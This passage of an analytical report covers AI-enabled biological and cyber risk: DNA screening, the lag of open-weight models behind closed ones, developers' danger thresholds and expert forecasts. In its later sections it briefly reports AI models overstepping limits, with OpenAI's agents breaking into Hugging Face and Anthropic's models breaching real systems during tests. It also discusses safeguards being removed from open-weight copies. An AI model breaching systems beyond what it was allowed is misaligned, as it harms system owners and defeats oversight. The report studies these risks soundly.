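Some barriers don't depend on the model. Biologists who need a particular piece of DNA usually send the sequence to a company, which makes it for them. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening can stop someone even if a model has already given them good advice.

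In 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it. A rule tied to federal funding doesn't bind buyers who have no federal grant.

Better models could also make screening harder. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that would pass screening and still work. Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for only one of ten targets. The company doubts that the test is a good guide to whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and plans to stop using it. If models improve at this, comparing orders with a list of known sequences will catch fewer dangerous orders. Checks on the customer should be affected much less, because they don't depend on recognising the sequence.

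## How soon open-weight models reach the same level

Safeguards on a closed model can keep an ability out of general reach only until people can get it elsewhere. Once a developer publishes the weights of an equally able model, anyone who can run it can avoid the closed model's filters, account reviews and identity checks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the time between the closed model's release and the open one's as preparation time for defenders. Nobody can undo the open release once other people have copied the weights.

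An open-weight model can become as useful to ordinary users as a closed model before it is as capable. Anthropic has an older model answer most biology questions that users ask Claude Fable 5, so an open-weight model only has to beat the older model to give users better answers to those questions.

### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's test score, finding the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counting the months between the two release dates. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with GPT-5.4, which had reached the same score 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the index used for the comparison and GLM-5.2 scored 51, so the gap in ability can be wide even when the lag is short.

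Epoch AI estimates how far open-weight models lag on its general capability index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own tests, as in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, adds an October 2026 estimate for computer security.

| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
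| General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | about 8 months | CAISI |
| General | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Computer security | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months | CAISI |
| Computer security | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Computer security | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On the simulated 32-step company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The gap has narrowed since 2025, when AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't cover abilities outside computer security or predict whether open-weight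 models will match the large jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

Epoch AI's four-month gap may understate how long safeguards last. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The gap in months also depends on whether it is counted forward from a closed model or back from an open-weight one. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed it with 151.6 in April 2026, more than eight months later. Counting back from Kimi K2.6 gives only five months, because Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 in November 2025. The backward count measures how far open developers trail, while the forward count measures how long a particular closed model stays ahead. The forward count is longer whenever an open-weight model passes several closed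 ones at once.

The lag between closed and open-weight models has clearly shrunk over the longer term, but it has shown no clear trend since 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The lag could grow if open developers switch to closed releases. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports that Alibaba may be making this switch to focus on profit, and that private data may widen the gap in specialised biology software.

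### A worked example in biology

OpenAI first treated one of its models as "High" for biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. Open-weight models would reach the same level in November 2025 with Epoch AI's four-month lag, or in March 2026 with the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro. We can compare the open-weight models available by then with o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model in July 2025, which scored 147.3 on Epoch AI's index.

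| Release | Open-weight model | Index score | Difference from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 145.8 | −1.5 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.6 | −1.7 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | −0.8 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | +0.9 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | +4.3 |

On these scores, an open-weight model passed o3 in January 2026, six months after OpenAI's decision. That falls between the two predictions. But the margins of error are several points wide, so the Qwen model released in July 2025 may already have been as good as o3.

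The example assumes that o3 is equal to ChatGPT agent, which also had tools. It also assumes that an average lag applies to a single case, that a general index tracks ability in biology, and that OpenAI's decision marks a real level of danger, although the company applied the label as a precaution.

Biology scores provide a partial check on the use of a general index. When Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models for its report on Beam, the lowest score on the human pathogens test was 48.3%, well above the 31% reference score for experts. One of the 13 was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. So within weeks of the "High" decision, people could download a model that beat specialists on a test of this kind. The best open-weight scores in 2026 were close to those of GPT-5.5, released that April:

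| Test | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% | about 60% |
| Human pathogens | 61.0% (Beam) | 64.7% | 66.5% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% | 67.6% |

How far open-weight models lag in biology seems to depend heavily on the test. Kimi K3 is nearly level with Sol in molecular biology, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights at the end of July 2026, only about a month after Sol's release. But on World-Class Biology, Kimi K3 is behind even GPT-5.5, though by only about five questions out of 96. Different testers scored the open and closed models and treated refusals differently, so small gaps mean little.

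The models used in the 2025 laboratory trial were roughly as capable as today's open-weight models, and novices who had them didn't do clearly better at lab work. The levels that open-weight models reach next may matter more. If the lag stays between four and eight months, they would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and May 2027. Defenders can repair some software in that time, but biological defences such as new vaccines or a national screening system usually take much longer.

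### What remains of the safeguards after release

A team at RAND led by Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist, studied several open-weight models in 2026. The team found that the models' abilities were comparable to those of the leading closed models, and that their safeguards don't last once the weights are public. Many capable groups could therefore use such a model's full abilities. After release, the developer can't tighten a filter or ban an account.

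Guerra also stresses that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards an attack. She would like safeguards that survive tampering, but says it is unclear whether anyone will achieve them. The most promising candidate is leaving hazardous texts out of the training data, as O'Brien's team did. Reflection AI filtered duplicates, personal data and sexual content out of Beam's training text, but postponed filters for specific harms until future models.

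Many open-weight models refuse few dangerous requests even before anyone modifies them. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious closed models refused almost all dangerous biology prompts, while the best open-weight model refused less than half. When Reflection AI later ran the same test with its own graders, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77% of the high-risk prompts, Beam 65% and gpt-oss-120b 61%, but none of the other ten models refused more than 36%. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Refusals can still deter casual users, who may never try to modify an open-weight model.

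### How Reflection AI tested Beam

Because release is permanent, developers have to do their most important testing beforehand, but few do it thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released since the start of 2025. Only one met all four evaluation practices they propose for such models, and most met none.

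Reflection AI, which released Beam in November 2026, did more testing than most. Besides the knowledge tests, it ran a trial with 20 people who had no background in science or engineering and no education beyond an undergraduate degree. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus in a laboratory, with no other source of help. An expert then marked each plan against 14 requirements. These marks made up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the sequence of stages.

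The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without this user, the Kimi K3 mean falls to 1.1.

Reflection AI acknowledges the main limits: the trial was tiny and covered only one virus, the difference wasn't statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It still concludes that neither model materially helps novices, which is a stronger claim than the data support. One high score among ten people is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The trial also had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure uplift.

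Refusals may also explain part of Beam's low score. Beam refuses far more dangerous biology prompts than Kimi K3, and Reflection AI doesn't describe removing that behaviour for the trial. If refusals lowered the score, it would understate the capability of a copy modified to stop refusing, which is the version a determined attacker would use. Reflection AI is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

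### Comparing a release with what is already available

The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3 because Reflection AI judges releases by their marginal risk, meaning the danger a new model adds to what people can already obtain. Anyone who wants an open-weight model of this ability can already download Kimi K3, whether or not Beam is released. By this standard, if Beam helps an attacker no more than Kimi K3 does, releasing it adds almost no danger and still brings benefits. Reflection AI therefore rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning it makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models.

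This seems a fair description of what one company's decision changes, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose developers consider a model acceptable if it raises a novice's chance of success by no more than a tenth over the best open-weight model so far. Ten such releases in a row could multiply the chance by 2.6, even though no single release made a material difference. The test also relies on earlier releases by other developers. If Moonshot released Kimi K3 without adequate testing, a developer who compares a new model with Kimi K3 is using a baseline that was never shown to be safe.

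Developers could avoid the problem by testing every new model against a fixed baseline, such as an internet-only group or an open-weight model from a set date, and measuring the total increase over that baseline. This would show when the available level had become dangerous, but it still wouldn't be useful for a single company to hold back while its competitors released equal models. Developers would have to agree on a limit, or governments would have to set one, before any developer crossed it.

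Marginal-risk tests can also miss changes in the cost of running a model. Reflection AI says that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models in its class. A model could therefore contain no more knowledge than Kimi K3 and still make the same help available to more people.

### Falling prices and smaller computers

Open-weight models are often much cheaper to use than the closed models they match. In January 2025, Epoch AI described the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the price. AISI paired open-weight models with closed ones and compared their costs, at advertised prices, on security tasks that both solved every time. The open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. Five months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, about a forty-fifth of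 the $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

Cheap attempts are most useful where a computer can check the result. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Cheap attempts help much less in laboratory biology.

The largest open-weight models still need expensive hardware. Beam has 501 billion parameters, and at four bits per parameter, a common form of compression, its weights take up about 250 gigabytes, roughly eight times the memory of a top consumer graphics card. Beam uses only 23 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the computation but not the memory it needs. Users who don't own this hardware can rent it. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed the same way, needs only about 15 gigabytes and can run at home.

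Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models' performance within a year. Small models probably take longer to catch up on specialised facts because they hold fewer of them, though web search can fill some of the gaps.

### What defenders of open release say

AISI and RAND both acknowledge that open-weight models have substantial benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. A laboratory can adapt one to its subject and rely on it not to change or disappear halfway through a project. An open-weight model may be the only good option for a scientist if a closed model's filter blocks their questions or its developer doesn't serve their country.

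Reflection AI argues that openness also improves safety, because outside researchers can inspect a model, attack it and find weaknesses that its developer missed. Some of this research, including part of AISI's own work, is impossible without the weights. Much of the evidence on how models store facts also comes from open-weight models. Reflection AI also argues that open release spreads the benefits of AI among many people instead of a few firms.

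Most of these benefits don't require publishing every model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for selective openness, with better technical and institutional safeguards, so that decisions made now don't rule out safe openness later, when models are more capable. A hospital that needs privacy can often use a model well below the most dangerous level. Safety researchers have a stronger case for using the most capable models, because weaknesses may appear only in those models, but a developer can give a vetted team access to the weights without publishing them.

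## What developers have forecast and which thresholds have been reached

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI models might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying the steps in such attacks that require expert knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could supply some of this knowledge, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that the models he expected in two to three years would "fill in all the missing pieces".

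The period he forecast therefore ran from July 2025 to July 2026. He predicted what models would be able to do, not that anyone would carry out an attack, and he gave no probability. In the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he also made the forecast conditional on a lack of appropriate safeguards. His spoken statement to the senators, which Justin Hendrix published in *Transcript* (2023), was starker because he left out that condition.

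Amodei called his forecast a straightforward extrapolation. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 6- to 20-fold a year, or anywhere from 32-fold in two years to 8,000-fold in three. Even with an exact figure, nobody could tell from it when a model will be able to explain a particular laboratory step. The prediction about biology depended mainly on the judgement of Anthropic and its advisers, and outsiders couldn't check it because Anthropic shared the details only in private briefings.

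### How a capability threshold works

Developers have since tried to replace such judgements with capability thresholds. OpenAI first published its thresholds in December 2023 and revised them in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework defines severe harm as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets each threshold at the ability a model would need to make such harm much more likely.

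To find out whether a model has the ability, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that almost never refuses requests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. If the results are worrying or unclear, it can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

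The evidence can point three ways:

- It rules the threshold out, because the model fails at something it would need to be able to do.
- It rules the threshold in, because the model has shown the ability.
- It does neither, and the company has to decide what to do without knowing.

In biology, the evidence tends neither to rule a threshold out nor to show that a model has reached it. A low score on a knowledge test can rule a threshold out, because a model that can't answer the questions can't give much help, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it. The threshold depends on what a novice could do with the answers, and nobody can ethically test that with a real weapon. As scores rise, developers therefore lose their evidence that a model is safe long before they have any proof that it is dangerous. They can still apply the stronger safeguards at that point, in which case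 the rating is precautionary.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response.

### How the definitions compare

Marshall and colleagues summarise Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, in their work on refusals. The others come from the companies' own frameworks.

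| Company | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biology and chemistry | Give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in making known threats |
| OpenAI | Critical, biology and chemistry | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Help people with a basic technical background pursue known weapons |
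| Anthropic | CB-2 | Help experts pursue new kinds of weapons |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked level, chemical to nuclear | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm |
| Google DeepMind | Critical level, chemical to nuclear | Help the same people enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI | High, computer security | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws |
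| OpenAI | Critical, computer security | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | Critical level, computer security | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |

The table has no row for Anthropic on computer security. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic put off setting a threshold in an earlier policy and dropped the category in February 2026, though it still tests for computer security abilities. OpenAI has no formal nuclear threshold. In 2025, it moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research.

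OpenAI bases its cyber thresholds on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its own on how much harm would follow. Anterola's team points out that one model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's critical level. Something similar seems to have happened in biology, where Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level and OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High, although both models outscored every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test. The difference in ratings doesn't show that GPT-5.5 knows more about viruses.

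The baselines are more alike. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Neither baseline rises with each release, at least in the threshold definitions.

### Which thresholds models have reached

| Date | Model | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stronger protections for biology | Anthropic couldn't rule the threshold out |
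| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Early-warning assessment |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, computer security | Precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Possibly Critical, computer security | OpenAI couldn't rule the threshold out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, computer security | OpenAI concluded from further tests that the model met the definition |
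| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | Anthropic's assessment |

Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having found that the model reached the company's danger threshold, because it could no longer rule out the risk as clearly as it had for earlier models. In Anthropic's trial, people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, well short of the fivefold gain set as the threshold. Epoch AI noted that the comparison group scored 25%, so a fivefold gain would have meant a score of 125%. No model could have reached the threshold unless scores could go above 100%.

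On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level, which its strongest reasoning model, o3, had not yet reached. A month later it rated ChatGPT agent High. The correct forecast is weak evidence of foresight, because OpenAI could see its unreleased models and decided their ratings itself. It has since given later releases the same rating, including GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a 2026 model for biological research.

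Google DeepMind took precautionary measures for Gemini 3 Pro, which set off the alert, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In April 2026 it added the lower "tracked" level to spot less extreme risks sooner, as Flynn, King and Dragan explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025, updated 2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were treating their models as potentially useful to novices.

No public evidence shows that a novice has reached any of these biological thresholds with a model's help. Marshall and colleagues write that Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4.8 in response to evidence that the model "could plausibly" help people with basic training. It is even less clear whether models have reached CB-2, the threshold for helping experts create new weapons. Anthropic has judged that its models remain below that threshold, but it was unsure enough to widen Fable 5's filters.

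Ratings have gone further in computer security than in biology. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a preliminary assessment, not a classification. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the definition. Confirmation took only 25 days because testers can watch a model break into a computer. In biology, nobody has confirmed a precautionary rating, more than a year after the first ones were issued.

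### How well the 2023 forecast has held up

Amodei was roughly right about computing power. His figures for chips imply growth of three- to tenfold a year, and published estimates of the actual rate fall within that range.

His prediction about knowledge has largely come true. Within the period he gave, models outscored specialists on most written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, and some of the protocols they wrote worked in a real laboratory. The evidence does not yet support his claim about "all the missing pieces". Many novices in the 2025 laboratory trial produced unworkable plans, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with newer models.

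It is unknown whether many more people could now carry out an attack, which was the concern behind the warning. Developers based the precautionary ratings on what they could not rule out, so the ratings can't settle the question. Anthropic's CB-1 rating is especially weak confirmation because Anthropic also made the forecast.

The condition about safeguards makes the forecast harder to check on closed models, which have them. Open-weight models are a fairer test, because many of them refuse few dangerous requests and Amodei told the senators that bad actors might turn to them if they became powerful enough. The best open-weight models had probably caught up with o3 by January 2026. If OpenAI was right to rate ChatGPT agent High, a comparable ability without effective safeguards probably arrived within the forecast period, though it may not have if the rating was too cautious.

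Amodei was less definite about other fields, but he suspected that similar misuse might be possible there. He was more right about computer security than about biology. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI declared Astra Critical about five weeks after his three-year forecast period ended. There is almost no public evidence either way for nuclear weapons, and only a little more for chemical weapons.

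Since a "substantial risk" could mean 20% or 70%, no outcome could have proved the forecast wrong. It was still a useful warning, because models soon knew more about laboratory biology than most specialists, at least as measured by written tests. The evidence since then falls well short of showing that untrained people would soon be making weapons.

### Whether developers exaggerate the danger

Amodei's testimony also shows why people suspect developers of exaggerating. He asked Congress to keep advanced chips and models away from adversaries and to make new models pass safety tests before release. Both policies could help an established American company, because a smaller rival may not be able to afford the tests. Warnings also advertise the product, since a customer who wants to find flaws in software learns from the Critical rating that Astra is unusually good at it.

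The main reply is that high ratings cost developers money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that Astra's safeguards can mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security. Amodei told the Senate that strict testing might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

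These costs don't settle the matter, because they are highest the first time a company reaches a level. Once it has built the safeguards, it can give the next model the same rating at little extra cost. Results from outside testers are better evidence. SecureBio and AISI, which don't sell models, have also found that leading models beat specialists on hard biology questions and are improving quickly at attacking computers.

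So developers don't seem to be inventing the abilities. The charge is stronger when it concerns whether those abilities will lead to harm. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) carried OpenAI's June forecast to a wide audience under an alarming headline. Readers who saw only that headline would have mistaken a precaution for a finding, because OpenAI admitted in its own post that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" and couldn't definitively predict misuse.

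### Whether developers grade themselves too leniently

Critics on the other side object that companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether their own products have passed. Anterola and colleagues think developers have set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often rely on private tests that outsiders can't verify. They worry that a company with vague thresholds can release models faster than a stricter competitor while claiming to be just as safe.

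OpenAI sets a high bar for severe harm, starting at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Safety laws in California and New York define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over one billion dollars in damage. OpenAI says that its safeguards also cover lesser harms and that a high bar keeps attention on the worst ones.

Companies can also change their thresholds and the risks they cover. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. That summer, it found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises OpenAI for downgrading or excluding important risks in its 2025 revision, but adds that other companies deserve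 some of the same criticisms. Google DeepMind can raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company concludes that the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it was.

Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind can consider competitors when deciding which protections are enough. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It has promised to do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, to announce the change, and to remain more protective than the competitor. Even with these limits, the clause brings back the problem of the rising baseline, because safeguards can weaken as other companies release less protected models, while the threshold stays fixed to the tools of 2021.

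Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's commitments about the Critical level. Under the 2025 framework, the company had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified them. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026 and doesn't appear to have published a new version before releasing Astra on 3 September.

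OpenAI responded to the rating by pausing Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules, holding back training, and limiting access to the most powerful cyber tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents these steps as part of a wider effort to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. OpenAI may well have specified adequate safeguards internally, but outsiders had no published standard to check them against. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the protections for research, internal use and public release, came out in November, more than two months after the launch.

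Companies have repeatedly accepted the burdens of a higher rating without proof that they had to, which is the best evidence against the charge that they rate their own models too leniently. Outside organisations also test many leading models before release. There is still a structural problem, because a company under commercial pressure has the final say on its own model.

It would be reasonable to expect the same company to exaggerate in general warnings and be lenient in decisions about particular products. A speech about the dangers of future models has no downside for the company and may win it influence, while a high risk rating for a finished model can delay its release.

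### Forecasts under the EU Code of Practice

A regulator could reduce both temptations by making companies state their expectations in advance. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories are expected to define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but must explain their assumptions. METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework based mainly on this chapter, with gaps for developers to fill in.

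Such an estimate could be much easier to check than the forecasts of 2023 and 2025. Amodei gave dates but no probability, and OpenAI referred only to "upcoming" models. If a company made many forecasts such as a 60% chance of reaching its next tier by June 2027, outsiders could see whether about 60% of them came true.

A company can make its own forecast come true by applying a precautionary rating, or make it fail by redefining the tier. It would be better to forecast a result that an outside tester measures, such as the share of AISI's expert-level security tasks that the company's next model will complete. This would work less well for biology, because a test score would not show how much the model helps a novice.

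## What experts and forecasters predict, and how accurate they have been

AI companies see more of their own models than outside forecasters do, and see them earlier, but they usually have more to gain or lose from their predictions about how dangerous those models will be. The best record of what outsiders expect AI to do in biology comes from two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. Both surveys include predictions that can now be checked against what happened.

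### How researchers collect and score forecasts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes expert elicitation as a formal way of gathering experts' judgements and combining them into probabilities. The judgements can come from subject specialists or from skilled general forecasters, such as superforecasters, who have done unusually well on past questions. Workshop participants also discussed using language models to imitate experts, though some worried that the method is new and lacks evidence.

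A good forecasting question names an event, a date and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. "What is the chance that a human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people in 2028?" has at least the first two, while "Will AI make biological attacks more likely?" has none of the three. Researchers can then ask for the same probability on the assumption that models have passed a certain test. The difference between the two answers is only a rough guide to how much that test matters, because if models pass a hard test early, AI has probably advanced in other ways too, and forecasters may be reacting to all of it.

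Surveys usually report the median answer, because one extreme answer can dominate an average. If five people answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.3% and the average is 4.3%. Researchers also report the range that covers the middle half of the answers. That range shows how much people disagree, not how unsure each person is.

For events that either happen or don't, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

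Brier score = (p − o)²

- p is the probability the forecaster gave.
- o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A single score mostly reflects luck, so researchers combine the scores from many questions.

The way researchers combine forecasters' scores can change who ranks higher. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), ten experts hired by the forecasting site Metaculus had a median Brier score (lower is better) of 0.0225 over 157 questions, equivalent to being off by 15 percentage points. Their mean score was 0.1573, because a minority of their forecasts were badly wrong. The paper compares the experts' median with a score of 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3 and concludes that the experts did far better. But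 Brier scores are normally means, and if o3's score is also a mean, o3 did slightly better than the experts.

### The 2025 survey of epidemic risk

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents gave a baseline estimate, then revised it for 13 scenarios in which models had gained particular abilities.

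In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if models matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters' figures below, and the estimate for combined abilities, come from *AI and Biological Risk*, an October 2025 post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures.

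| Assumption | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| Models match the top virologists on the written test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Models have several abilities, including helping 10% of non-experts to make a live virus | 2.3% | 3% |
| Models enable 50% of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% | – |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | – |

The safeguards in the last row are a requirement that developers keep the leading models closed, protection against tricks that get around a model's refusals, and laws in major economies that make DNA companies screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove nearly 90% of the added risk.

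The 0.4% estimate doesn't describe present conditions, because the world has so far adopted only part of the package. Anyone can download open-weight models that score close to the best closed ones on several biology tests. Teran reports that two US senators introduced a bill in February 2026 to make DNA screening mandatory. Later in the year, the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a headline from the journal Science in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

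The experts' estimates are also hard to reconcile with one another. They gave a higher risk if models scored well on a written test (1.5%) than if models let half of non-experts make a live virus (1.25%), although the second ability is much closer to an actual attack. The difference may be noise in the medians, or the experts may have read a high test score as a sign of many other abilities. Either way, the rough size of the increase is more reliable than the exact figures.

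### When the forecasters expected these abilities

Most of the experts thought models would reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. Most participants expected models to outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the written test only after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio then gave the test to teams of virologists and found that o3 could already match a top team in April 2025. The participants had made their forecasts only months earlier, and most of those forecasts were more than five years too late.

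Models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Nobody has published evidence that they have met the conditions that involve non-experts succeeding in a laboratory.

Taken literally, the 2025 survey implies that the median expert should have raised their estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to about 1.5% once o3 matched the virologists. The Institute's next survey began after that result was known, and its median was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But it suggests that people find a test score less alarming once a model has reached it and nothing terrible has followed. They may have been right to discount the score, or they may have got used to it.

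### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The second survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, was about the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
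|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts were between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately, and the virologists least accurately. Virologists may forget how hard their everyday work was to learn, though the trial's organisers had also been too optimistic.

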